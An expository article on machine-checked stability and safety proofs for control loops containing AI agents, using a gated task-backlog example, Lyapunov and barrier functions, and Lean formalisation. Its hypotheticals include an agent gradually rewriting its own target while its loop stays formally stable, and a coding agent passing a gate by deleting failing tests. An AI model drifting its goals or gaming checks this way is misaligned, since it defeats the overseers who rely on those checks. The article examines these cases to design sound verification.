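# Machine-checked proofs of stability for AI agent control loops: what certification requires

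## Control loops, stability and proof assistants

A machine-checked proof of stability is a mathematical argument that a system under repeated correction settles near its target, written so that a computer program can check every step. The subject combines two older ones, control theory and formal verification. Control theorists study when feedback makes a system stable or unstable. In formal verification, computer scientists prove that programs and machines behave as their specifications require. The combination has a new use in AI agents. An agent built on a language model acts on a system, reads what happened and acts again. A proof about this loop has to hold even though nobody can list in advance everything the model will propose.

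### The loop and its parts

A textbook hosted by Caltech defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that each influence the other. In a control loop, one system, the controller, reads the state of another, the plant, acts on it, and reads the result. The plant can be a vehicle, a patient or a computer network. According to a University of Illinois lecture, sensors take the measurements, actuators act on the plant, and the control law is the rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals. James Watt's centrifugal governor, which he patented in 1788 to regulate the speed of a steam engine, combined sensing, control and actuation in one device. A disturbance is any influence on the plant that the controller does not determine, including errors and attacks.

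Write x(k) for the state at step k, u(k) for the controller's action and w(k) for the disturbance. A loop that runs in steps then has the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where f describes how the plant responds.

A language model agent fits this description easily. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes an agentic system as a model inside a control loop, in which the model proposes actions, the surrounding software executes them as tool calls (network requests, shell commands, changes to files), and the new observations go back to the model. Tools that read are the sensors and tools that write are the actuators. In *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), for example, the agents configure the defences of a computer network, so the network is the plant and the attacker is the disturbance.

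Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, put the same picture into equations. They start with the usual state, input, observation and disturbance, then add a memory that changes with each reading and tool outputs that arrive late. An agent can receive the same reading twice and act differently because its memory has changed in between, so the state of the whole loop includes the agent's memory as well as the plant's state.

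Stopping is separate from stability. The agents in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) run until they finish the task or hit an execution bound, such as the maximum number of turns in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. A turn limit prevents an endless loop but doesn't limit how far the plant is from its target when the turns run out.

### A backlog with an AI controller

Suppose a team wants to keep a backlog of tasks at a target size. Let x(k) be the deviation from the target at step k, positive when the backlog is too long. At each step an AI reads x(k) and proposes a correction u(k). Between the AI and the backlog sits a gate, ordinary software that lets through only actions meeting a fixed rule. Here the rule is

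u = −c·x, with c between 0.3 and 0.7,

so each correction must remove between 30% and 70% of the deviation. If a proposal breaks the rule, the gate sends u = −0.5·x instead, because sending nothing would leave the deviation uncorrected. Unplanned arrivals and departures then add a disturbance w(k) of size at most 3. Altogether:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k) = (1 − c)·x(k) + w(k).

Since c lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so does 1 − c. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, which gives

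|x(k+1)| ≤ (1 − c)·|x(k)| + |w(k)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 3.

The last expression does not depend on the AI. The inequality therefore holds however the AI chooses c, even if it chooses at random or with intent to harm and changes its choice at every step.

Applying it k times produces a geometric series, 3·(1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …), whose sum approaches 3/0.3 = 10. The exact result is

|x(k)| ≤ 10 + 0.7^k·(|x(0)| − 10).

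From a starting deviation of 100 the bound falls quickly at first and then flattens out:

| Step | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 73 |
| 2 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10.1 |

In the limit the deviation is at most 10, but it may stay above 10 at every step. If the AI always picks c = 0.3 and the disturbance is always +3, the backlog follows the table exactly and approaches 10 from above without ever reaching it. Improving the bound therefore requires a narrower gate or smaller disturbances.

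Without the gate, an AI that overcorrects could make the loop unstable. With c = 2.5 and no disturbance, a deviation of 100 becomes −150, then 225, then −337.5.

### Stability, input-to-state stability and safety

Switch the disturbance off for a moment. The target is stable if states that start near it stay near it. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, give the textbook definition, which for the backlog reads:

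for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(k)| < ε for all k ≥ 0.

Stability means that for every tolerance ε there is a starting range δ such that a loop starting within δ of the target always stays within ε of it. Asymptotic stability also requires x(k) to tend to 0 from every start in some neighbourhood of the target. The undisturbed backlog has both properties, since |x(k)| ≤ 0.7^k·|x(0)| and we can take δ = ε. A loop with c fixed at 2 is stable but not asymptotically stable, because from a start of 5 it alternates between −5 and 5 without converging to 0.

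With disturbances both definitions fail, even for a well-behaved loop. A backlog exactly on target moves to 3 as soon as a disturbance of 3 arrives. Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the replacement. In the discrete-time version that Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, state, there must be functions β and γ with

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w|).

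The first term grows with the starting deviation but fades to zero as k increases. The second is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. For the backlog, β is 0.7^k·|x(0)| and γ is the largest |w| divided by 0.3, which is 10 when the largest |w| is 3. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* explains that the starting state may dominate early on, but later only the disturbance matters.

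ISS is a stronger property than asymptotic stability without disturbance. Sontag's counterexample is the continuous-time system dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, with outside input u. When u = 0, the state returns to zero. But the restoring push never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 makes the state grow without limit. Similarly, if the team could clear at most 2 tasks per step, disturbances of 3 would lengthen the backlog by 1 task at every step.

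Stability arguments can also use ISS to account for model error. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat a hallucination as a bounded disturbance and the model's response time as a delay. If the loop would be ISS with an ideal model, the real loop should stay within a range that grows with the model's error. They call this a design template and not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template needs a bound on how wrong the model can be, and the backlog's gate enforces one.

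Safety is a different kind of property. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the notion to Leslie Lamport's work of 1977 on program correctness: safety means that bad things do not happen, liveness that good things eventually do. They count asymptotic stability as an example of liveness. In a control loop, safety becomes invariance. A set S of allowed states is invariant if

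x(0) in S implies x(k) in S for all k ≥ 0.

It is enough to check one step from every state in S. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) distinguishes a control-invariant set, where some action keeps the state inside, from a forward-invariant set, where the given controller keeps it inside. An unpredictable AI behind a gate needs a stricter check than either, because every action the gate allows must keep the state inside, whatever the disturbance. The interval from −10 to 10 passes this check because 0.7·10 + 3 = 10, but the interval from −5 to 5 fails because 0.7·5 + 3 = 6.5, which is outside the interval.

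Neither property implies the other. The loop with c = 2 and no disturbance stays in the interval from −5 to 5 but never converges. Any c up to 1.7 would satisfy the same 0.7·|x| + 3 bound, yet c = 1.7 would move a backlog from 100 above target to 70 below it in a single step. That loop is stable, but it is unsafe if running out of work is forbidden.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Few loops are simple enough to solve step by step as above. The usual alternative is to find a function of the state whose behaviour over one step is enough to prove stability over all steps.

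For stability, this is a Lyapunov function, a continuous, non-negative measure V(x) of distance from the target that is zero only at the target and does not grow as the loop runs. If V also shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, the state converges. For the undisturbed backlog, V(x) = |x| works because it shrinks by at least 30% per step.

Doll and Shames close a gap in those conditions by also requiring that some set of states with V below a positive level be compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded). A hand proof can omit this kind of side condition without anyone noticing. The condition is needed because a loop that runs in steps can jump. For example, let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), and consider a loop that sends x to 1/x and keeps 0 at 0. V has the same value at x and 1/x, so it never grows. But a state at 0.1 lands on 10, and the closer a state starts to the target at 0, the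 further away it lands.

With disturbances, V may rise a little. Culbertson and colleagues give the condition for ISS as a trade between a decrease that depends on the state and an increase that depends on the disturbance. In the backlog it reads

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −0.3·|x(k)| + |w(k)|.

If |w| is at most 3, the right-hand side is negative whenever |x| exceeds 10, which gives the limit of 10.

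A barrier function does the corresponding job for safety. Its sign separates allowed from forbidden states, and the loop cannot carry it across zero. For the interval from −10 to 10 take h(x) = 10 − |x|, positive inside and negative outside. The one-step bound gives

h(x(k+1)) ≥ 10 − (0.7·|x(k)| + 3) = 0.7·h(x(k)),

so h never turns negative if it does not start negative. *BarrierBench* (2025) uses the opposite sign and a stricter rule, under which the function may not rise at all. The backlog breaks the stricter rule with this particular function: a disturbance of 3 at the target takes |x| − 10 from −10 up to −7, harmlessly. Ames and colleagues make a similar complaint about using Lyapunov functions for safety. They keep the state inside every smaller region as well as the one that matters, which is more than safety needs. Demanding a barrier function loses nothing in principle, though,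 since *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that a discrete-time system is safe exactly when one exists.

### Proof and test

A tester could run the backlog loop ten thousand times with random choices of c and w and never see a deviation settle near 10, but that would be weak evidence that none can. If the tester draws w evenly between −3 and 3, the chance of ten disturbances in a row above 2.5 is about one in 62 billion. With the weakest correction, ten such disturbances push the deviation from 0 to above 8, and an attacker who controls w can choose them.

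The inequality |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 3 holds for that sequence and every other, because its derivation used only the ranges of x, c and w. Testing can check only some of the infinitely many cases. Testing has the advantage on the real system, however, because it runs the actual gate and clock, while the proof covers only the equations that model them.

### What a proof assistant checks

*How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties* (Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues, 2024) describes stability proofs as tedious, error-prone and often reliant on hidden assumptions. It cites researchers who found and fixed errors in an earlier manual proof while proving the stability of an inverted pendulum on a cart in the proof assistant Coq.

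A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in it by people or machines. The main ones here are Lean, Rocq (the current name of Coq) and Isabelle/HOL. In Lean, as Doll and Shames describe it, a user states a theorem and builds the proof with tactics, which are commands that split a goal into simpler goals or close it. One tactic proves linear inequalities, such as the last step in the backlog example. The tactics produce a complete proof in a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A bug in a tactic can make a proof attempt fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a wrong proof. According to *What is the kernel?*, the purpose of this design is to give users elaborate tools without anyone having to trust those tools to trust the result.

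The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Lean's reference manual includes this qualification when it describes what a successful check shows. For example, someone might type the bound on a disturbance w as |w| ≤ −3 instead of |w| ≤ 3. No disturbance satisfies the mistyped bound, so every claim about the loop that assumes it becomes provable, including false ones.

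### What the backlog's bound takes for granted

Everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold, and that the proof itself does not check, forms the trusted base. It includes the kernel and the definitions. For the backlog it also includes several facts about the world:

- The readings are fresh. The correction at step k uses x(k) and not some earlier value; a loop that acts on old readings tolerates less correction before it starts to swing.
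- The arithmetic is exact. Computers round, and tasks come whole. Rounding each correction to a whole task adds an error of up to 0.5 per step, which moves the limit from 10 to about 11.7.
- The gate works. It applies the rule as written, it always has a valid action to send, and the AI has no other route to the backlog. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* makes a similar bargain: its proof covers even a model under an attacker's influence, provided every modelled effect passes through the enforcement layer.
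- The team can carry out the correction in full, even when it amounts to 70 tasks in one step.
- The disturbance never exceeds 3.

The last of these is often the hardest to defend. Culbertson and colleagues show that under Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, the state has zero probability of staying in any fixed bounded region forever. In the backlog, one disturbance larger than 17 pushes the state out of the interval from −10 to 10, wherever in the interval it started. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disturbance, the chance of avoiding one is 37% over a thousand steps and below 1% over five thousand. Culbertson and colleagues therefore offer a weaker guarantee, a bound that holds with high probability over a finite number of steps. Du and Chan likewise assume only a probabilistic limit on a language model's error.

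A stability certificate is a mathematical object, a Lyapunov or barrier function together with a proof that it meets its conditions. For the backlog, one such certificate is V(x) = |x| with the inequality it satisfies. Certification, by contrast, is an official decision by an authority or assessor that a system may be used. A kernel can confirm that 3/0.3 is 10, but an assessor will also want to know who measured the 3, over what period, and what happens to the backlog when the gate crashes.

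## Choosing the property and modelling the agent

A proof about a control loop is a proof about a model of that loop, so before using a proof assistant, engineers have to decide which property to prove and how to model each part of the real system. They can usually describe the plant with equations, either already known or derived from measurements. The AI is harder to model. A language model is a mathematical function in principle, but it has billions of parameters and usually picks each word partly at random, so nobody can write its behaviour as an equation short enough to reason about.

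### Which part is the controller

In the backlog, the AI and the gate together form the controller, but other divisions are possible. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller. The harness is the software around the model that builds its context, passes on its tool calls, checks its output and decides when to retry or stop. The model receives only what the harness gives it, so the paper treats the model as an open-loop policy, meaning one with no feedback of its own. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), the language model is the plant, and the controller is a policy that chooses what goes into its context. That paper offers only empirical evidence of stability, because the plant responds at random and so doesn't allow the deterministic analysis that a Lyapunov certificate relies on.

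Eslami and Yu treat the agent as part of the controller and rank agents by how much of the controller they can change while it runs. At level 1 the agent follows a fixed policy. At level 2 it adapts parameters and builds up memory, at level 3 it switches between ready-made strategies or tools, at level 4 it restructures the workflow, and at level 5 it rewrites its own goals. Adaptation, switching and restructuring each have a standard stability argument when they occur alone. For switching, one such argument relies on a limit on how often the controller may switch. Combined, the three can destabilise a loop that would stay stable under any one of them. This problem does not arise for the backlog up to level 3, because its bound holds however often the AI changes c.

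The harness is the most convenient place to put a guarantee that must be proved, because it is ordinary code and need not change when the model does. It also seems to have a large effect on performance. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. The study's design somewhat favours this result, because the three models had similar leaderboard scores and the weakest harness had no retries or checks.

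Task scores are not stability, though. Zhang and colleagues do define stability for an agent. If V(s) is the distance from state s to the set of states consistent with the goal, an agent run is stable when

E[V(s(t+1)) | s(t)] ≤ V(s(t)),

so that the expected distance never grows. They leave the distance to be chosen for each task and do not prove the inequality for any harness.

### Four ways to model the AI

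**A bounded disturbance.** Suppose the ideal correction to the backlog is −0.5·x and the AI, with no gate, always proposes something within 2 tasks of it. The error then joins the arrivals and departures:

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5·|x(k)| + 2 + 3,

which gives a limit of 5/0.5 = 10. The theorem is ISS, with the AI's error as part of the disturbance. To use it, the team must know what the ideal action is and how far the AI can stray from it. The proof ignores any pattern in the errors and assumes that they always push the wrong way.

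**An arbitrary choice from a permitted set.** The gated backlog example models the AI this way. The team needs to know only that the gate works, because the bound holds for every permitted choice. The cyber defence agents in *Stable Agentic Control* can be described the same way, since they choose from a fixed catalogue of actions. The drawback is that the bound doesn't tighten when the agent chooses well. An AI that always picked c = 0.7 would hold the deviation to about 4.3 in the long run, but the proof can only establish a bound of 10. The designer also has to find a permitted set small enough to be safe and large enough to be useful, which is much easier when the agent chooses a number than when it writes a shell command.

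**A function with a proved bound.** Suppose a small neural network computes u, and a verifier proves that for every x between −100 and 100 its output lies within 2 of −0.5·x. The limit is again 10, but the error bound is now proved from the network's weights rather than assumed. A deviation of 100 is followed by one of at most 55, so the state never leaves the range that the bound covers. Retraining the network voids the bound. Size is the bigger obstacle. Du and Chan report that exact verification of neural networks is computationally infeasible at the scale of language models and transfers poorly to models whose outputs are sentences.

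The AI can be modelled as a random process. Suppose an ungated AI picks c = 0.5 nine times out of ten and c = 2.5 otherwise, independently of everything else. The deviation halves or grows by half, so on average its size changes by a factor of 0.9·0.5 + 0.1·1.5 = 0.6 per step. With disturbances of up to 3, the average size ends up at no more than 3/0.4 = 7.5. This is lower than the gate's bound of 10, but the gate's bound holds for every run, not just on average. Five overcorrections in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 and multiply the deviation by about 7.6. An attacker who can trigger overcorrections can make the backlog diverge.

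A probabilistic model of the agent can also show that a loop finishes. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) covers a loop in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. It models the loop as a chain of four stages, from code generation to SMT solving. If every attempt at a stage succeeds with probability at least δ, the loop finishes with probability 1 and needs at most 4/δ attempts on average, or 16 when δ is 0.25. The theorem does not supply a value for δ, and if a program is beyond the language model's ability, δ is zero and there is no bound.

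*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates such probabilities by grouping the steps in an agent's logs into a few states and counting the transitions between them. It also tests whether the next state depends only on the current one. On held-out runs from seven controlled sets of logs, the fitted chain predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps with an error of at most 0.053. The paper leaves testing on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks to future work. Even a well-fitted chain describes the agent as it was when the logs were recorded, so a new model version or a hostile user can invalidate it.

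### How large is the model's error?

Du and Chan adopt the bounded-disturbance model in their survey of language models in control loops. They sort the literature by the language model's role. If it works offline, for example by writing controller code that engineers verify before use, the classical guarantees still hold in full. If it supervises a certified fast controller by adjusting targets or settings, the fast controller can remain stable. If it issues the commands itself, the remaining assurance is weak or empirical.

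For the supervising role, they write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. They then assume a limit on the probability of large errors,

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε),

and that an error of δ in the setting changes the control action by at most L·|δ| for some constant L. A limited error then means a limited disturbance, and ISS does the rest.

The backlog shows where this can go wrong. There the AI's setting is c and the action is −c·x, so an error of δ changes the action by |δ|·|x|. No constant L works for every x, because the same mistake does more damage when the backlog is long. If the ideal c is 0.5 and the error is at most 2, the error is bounded, yet the AI may choose c = 2.5 and the loop diverges. What matters is whether the error is small enough:

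|x(k+1)| ≤ (0.5 + |δ|)·|x(k)| + 3,

which gives a finite limit only if |δ| stays below 0.5 by some margin. The gate's range of 0.3 to 0.7 is exactly the condition |δ| ≤ 0.2.

This is a small-gain argument from control theory. The small-gain theorem, which Doll and Shames have formalised in Lean, concerns two systems that feed into each other and requires that they not amplify signals around the loop. In the backlog, an error of size e in the action can shift the long-run deviation by 2e, and a deviation of size |x| can cause an error of |δ|·|x|. The product of the two factors, 2|δ|, is below 1 when |δ| is below 0.5.

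Even where L exists, someone has to supply β, and Du and Chan acknowledge that this part is unsolved. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its output probabilities do not measure its error rate, and the bound the argument requires is generally unavailable. One candidate they discuss is conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets a model defer to a person when it is too uncertain. Its standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. That assumption may not hold for an agent in a loop, because the agent's earlier actions, including its mistakes, affect what it sees next.

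It is therefore usually easier to enforce a bound, as the backlog's gate does, than to estimate one.

### Matching the property to the system

Preconditions and postconditions, which are used in program verification, are a fourth kind of property besides stability, ISS and safety. A precondition must hold before a step, and the step guarantees that the postcondition holds afterwards. Which property to prove first depends on how the agent can fail.

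A drug pump needs a safety property that rules out overdoses, because asymptotic stability would allow one as long as the drug level later returned to its target. Suppose the limit is 4 units in any hour. The precondition for each dose should be that the past hour's total plus the new dose is at most 4 units. The postcondition is then that the total is at most 4 units, and the total can only fall between doses, so the set of allowed totals is invariant. Capping each dose at 1 unit would not be enough, since five 1-unit doses in an hour would exceed the limit. A pump that never delivers anything also satisfies the safety property, so the designer must separately require that the patient gets enough of the drug.

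A drone needs both a stability property and a safety property. Input-to-state stability (ISS) suits its position because wind constantly disturbs it. Under ISS, the drone stays within a distance of its path that depends on the strength of the gusts. A separate barrier function keeps it out of forbidden airspace. The two properties interact, so if gusts can push the drone 2 metres off course, its planned path should stay at least 2 metres from any wall. For groups of agents such as drone swarms, Du and Chan find only one design with a real safety guarantee today, in which the language model proposes movements and a certified filter can correct them.

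Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a better fit for a server scaler, which adds and removes machines as traffic changes. An ISS proof limits how far the queue grows in a surge and shows that the effect fades afterwards. Asymptotic stability only describes what would happen if traffic stayed constant, and a hard cap on waiting times can't be proved without a cap on traffic.

For a coding agent, pre- and postconditions are the natural choice. Suppose a gate accepts an edit only if it reduces the number of failing tests. If 12 tests fail at the start, the gate can accept at most 12 edits, and the count never rises, whatever the model proposes. This does not prove that the count reaches zero, because the model may stop proposing edits that the gate accepts. The specification also needs the precondition that edits do not change the tests, because deleting the 12 failing tests would also bring the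 count to zero.

Such a proof has to assume any claim about how often the model succeeds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which contains Lean proofs about agentic coding, includes the statistical claim as an explicit hypothesis in the formal statement of any result that depends on it. The kernel checks that the result follows from the hypothesis, but the hypothesis itself has to be tested by measurement.

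### When the state is text

Some of what a language model agent works on is numeric, such as the number of failing tests, but much of it is text. Stability requires a distance and a target, which text does not inherently have, so researchers have tried to define them.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, used a dynamical system in semantic space to model a loop that feeds a language model its own output. Tacheny converted each sentence into a vector with an embedding model and measured the distance between sentences with a similarity score calibrated on human judgments, where 1 means identical meaning. The paper defines three regimes. A contractive loop eventually stays within one cluster of similar texts, an oscillatory loop cycles among several clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles.

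The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1), one starting sentence about music and two prompts, each applied 50 times. One prompt was to make the wording slightly more natural while keeping exactly the same meaning. The other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea.

| Measurement | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to previous sentence | above 0.85 | below 0.5 |
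| Similarity to starting sentence | about 0.75 | below 0.2 |
| Clusters found | 5, 2 or 1, depending on the radius | none |
| Regime | contractive | exploratory |

No oscillatory loop appeared. The prompt clearly made a difference, but the rewriting run fits the label "contractive" only loosely. At the middle radius, the last cluster covers steps 21 to 50, and the algorithm treated 9 of those 30 sentences as outliers. The meaning also drifted. In the starting sentence, music connects people across "cultures and generations", but by step 50 the generations had become "time zones".

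Tacheny disclaims any formal guarantee of convergence. Measurements like these cannot provide one for several reasons, the simplest being that small steps do not imply convergence. A state that moves in one direction by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on has moved a total of about 4.5 after 50 steps and is moving by only 0.02 per step, yet it eventually passes every bound.

Contraction in the mathematical sense is also about pairs of states: each step must bring any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. With c fixed and no disturbance, two backlogs that start 10 tasks apart are at most 7 apart one step later. A single run contains no such comparison, so *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) lists contraction of repeated self-revision as an assumption and notes that one trajectory cannot verify it across different starting texts.

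*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) did compare runs, and found that pairs of 30-step runs of GPT-4o-mini from the same prompt, with no interference, ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Kaplanski also inserted text partway through, which is close to measuring ISS by experiment. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens (about 300 words) moved roughly 36% of runs out of their original cluster, and they were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept its full history, the figure was about 50%. The harness controls how much history is kept, so here too the surrounding software partly determines how the loop responds to a disturbance.

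Whether a loop looks stable also depends on the measure. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase sentences 15 times and compared the results by edit distance, which counts changed characters. They found a two-step cycle, in which each paraphrase resembles the one two rounds earlier. Tacheny's rewriting loop, a similar task, looked contractive. The models and prompts differed, but both findings could be true of the same run, since a measure of meaning barely registers a switch between two wordings. Likewise, recording only |x| for the alternating backlog with c = 2 would give a constant 5.

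A model that returns a text unchanged may still change it in a later round. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. At temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, every abstract reached a round that left it unchanged, yet 4 of the 50 changed in the final round. A fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, so the model was not behaving as one. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts reached an unchanged round, and 19 of them were changing again at the end.

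*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) replaces a theorem with a measurement. An earlier version claimed that a loop between a writer and a critic, both language models, was a contraction with a unique fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nothing showed that the contraction factor was below 1, as the claim required. In tests on 60 questions, the distance between successive drafts fell on average, but it fell steadily in only about 5% of runs. The paper still proves that the loop stops, because a counter ends it after a set number of rounds. Shrivastava calls this result machine-checked, but it was checked with a test suite, not a proof assistant.

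Stability can be defined for text once someone has chosen a distance and a target, but a proof also needs a rule that the software enforces. For example, a gate could reject any draft whose embedding is further from that of a reference text than the previous draft's was. The distance would then never grow, and the proof would take one line. But the proof would only cover embeddings, and two prescriptions that differ only in dose, 5 mg or 50 mg, may have very similar embeddings.

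### Stable around the wrong target

Kaplanski points out that "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination." A loop that controls a backlog can likewise be stable around the wrong target. Let b be the length of the backlog and r the target, so that x = b − r. The inequality |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 3 contains x but not r, so if someone enters a target of 500 instead of 50, the proof still holds, and in the limit the loop keeps the backlog between 490 and 510.

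An agent at Eslami and Yu's level 5, which can rewrite its goals, could get there gradually. Suppose it may move r by at most 1 per step. Each move acts as an extra disturbance, so

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 4,

and the limit rises only from 10 to about 13.3. The loop still tracks its target closely. But within 450 steps the target can travel from 50 to 500, and the backlog will follow it.

The remedy is to prove a bound on b as well as x. If the gate also keeps r between 40 and 60, the backlog ends up between about 27 and 73, whatever the AI does with the target. This still relies on a correct count. If the sensor misses 20 tasks, the loop keeps the reported deviation between -10 and 10 while the true deviation is between 10 and 30, and only a comparison with the real backlog would reveal the difference.

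## Proving stability in a proof assistant

People must read and agree with the statement of a formal theorem, but its proof only has to pass the kernel's check. The bound on the backlog is simple enough to prove directly. Loops with more variables usually need a general theorem about Lyapunov functions, and several groups have formalised such theorems since 2017. Someone still has to find the Lyapunov function, and language models now do some of that work.

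### The backlog in Lean

In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) introduce Lean to control engineers with the loop x(k+1) = a·x(k). They prove by induction that if a lies between −1 and 1, a state that starts between −r and r never leaves that interval. The claim holds at step 0 by assumption, and a single-step lemma shows that if it holds at step k, it also holds at step k+1.

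The backlog needs a slightly longer statement, because the factor can change at every step and a disturbance arrives each time. In Lean it could read:

```
theorem backlog_bound (x u w : ℕ → ℝ)
  (gate  : ∀ k, ∃ c : ℝ, 0.3 ≤ c ∧ c ≤ 0.7 ∧ u k = -c * x k)
  (dist  : ∀ k, |w k| ≤ 3)
  (plant : ∀ k, x (k+1) = x k + u k + w k) :
  ∀ k, |x k| ≤ 10 + 0.7^k * (|x 0| - 10)
```

The first line introduces three sequences of real numbers: the deviations, the actions and the disturbances. The next three lines are hypotheses about the gate, the disturbances and the plant. The last line is the conclusion.

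At step 0 the right-hand side equals |x(0)|, so the bound holds. If it holds at step k, the one-step inequality gives

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 3 ≤ 0.7·(10 + 0.7^k·(|x(0)| − 10)) + 3 = 10 + 0.7^(k+1)·(|x(0)| − 10),

because 0.7·10 + 3 is 10 again. For the one-step inequality, a user can take the rule about the size of a sum from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The AI does not appear in the theorem statement, and u can be any sequence of actions that passes the gate. If the second line instead required u(k) to be some fixed function of x(k), the theorem would cover only an AI that always takes the same action when it gets the same reading, which language model agents often don't do.

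The theorem must also cover every sequence of permitted actions, because actions that are stable when repeated alone can be unstable when combined. Suppose an agent manages two queues whose deviations from their targets are p and q, and the gate permits two actions. Action A replaces (p, q) with (2q, 0), and action B replaces it with (0, 2p). Repeating either action brings both queues to their targets within two steps. But an agent that alternates between them, starting with B, takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), then to (0, 8), and so on. One way to prove the theorem is to find a single measure of distance from the target that no permitted action increases. |x| is such a measure for the undisturbed backlog, but none exists for the two queues.

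Whether a loop passes also depends on the exact property being proved. *Formal Verification of Control Systems Properties with Theorem Proving* (2014) describes an automatic check of the same one-variable loop with a quadratic Lyapunov function. The check requires the function to decrease whenever the state is nonzero, so the proof fails if |a| ≥ 1. When a = 1, the state stays constant. Mejari and colleagues' theorem accepts that loop and the 2014 check rejects it. Both results are correct, because only the 2014 check requires convergence.

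### A Lyapunov theorem for points, sets and jumps

The Lean library of Doll and Shames defines stability in a form that looks unlike the textbook one:

```
∀ s ∈ l, ∃ s' ∈ l, ∀ t ∈ I, ∀ x ∈ s', Φ t x ∈ s
```

Here Φ t x is the state at time t of a loop that started at x, and I is the set of times under consideration. The filter l is a collection of sets that makes "near the target" precise. If the target is a point, l contains every set that includes some open ball around the point. The line means that for every neighbourhood s of the target there is a neighbourhood s' such that a loop starting in s' always stays in s. This is the ε-δ definition of stability, stated with neighbourhoods instead of numbers.

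One definition covers many cases. If the target is a set of states instead of a point, only l changes. The times can be whole numbers or real numbers.

The Lyapunov theorem concerns a target set K and a map Φ that leaves every state unchanged at the initial time. K is stable if there is a function V such that:

1. V is continuous.
2. V is never negative and is zero exactly on K.
3. V(Φ(t, x)) never increases as t increases.
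4. For some δ₀ > 0, the states with V ≤ δ₀ form a compact set.

The proof uses sublevel sets, the sets of states where V is at most some δ. Let S be any neighbourhood of K. The main step is to show that S contains a sublevel set. If it contained none, we could pick for every n a state a(n) outside S with V(a(n)) ≤ 1/(n+1). From some point on, all these states lie in the compact set of condition 4, so a subsequence converges. V is continuous, so it is zero at the limit, and the limit is therefore in K. But then the subsequence must eventually enter S, which contradicts our choice of states outside S. So S contains a sublevel set, and we can choose one with δ below δ₀. By condition 3, a loop that starts in this sublevel set stays in it, and therefore stays in S.

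Doll and Shames point out that almost all of this argument is about V. The argument does not require Φ to be continuous, so the theorem also covers hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden jumps. Examples include a heater controlled by a thermostat and a server cluster that an agent can restart. The argument is also easier to formalise than the usual proof because it needs no estimates of distance.

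The version for sets is the useful one when there are disturbances, because the target itself is not stable under them. For the backlog, let K be the interval from −10 to 10, and let V(x) be the distance from x to K, which is |x| − 10 outside K and 0 inside. The one-step bound gives V(x(k+1)) ≤ 0.7·V(x(k)), so condition 3 holds, and the other conditions are easy to check.

Φ has to be a single function, but the AI and the disturbances can take the backlog along many different paths. The theorem only requires an order in which some times come before others, so we can let t be the list of all corrections and disturbances so far. One list comes before another if the second begins with the first. Φ(t, x) is then the state that results from applying the list t to the starting state x, and "for all t" in the definition becomes "for all sequences of actions and disturbances".

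The general theorem shows that a backlog that starts close to the interval stays close to it. This result is weaker than the theorem proved by induction, which also shows how fast the backlog approaches the interval, but the general theorem is more useful for loops whose path has no simple formula.

### The small-gain theorem

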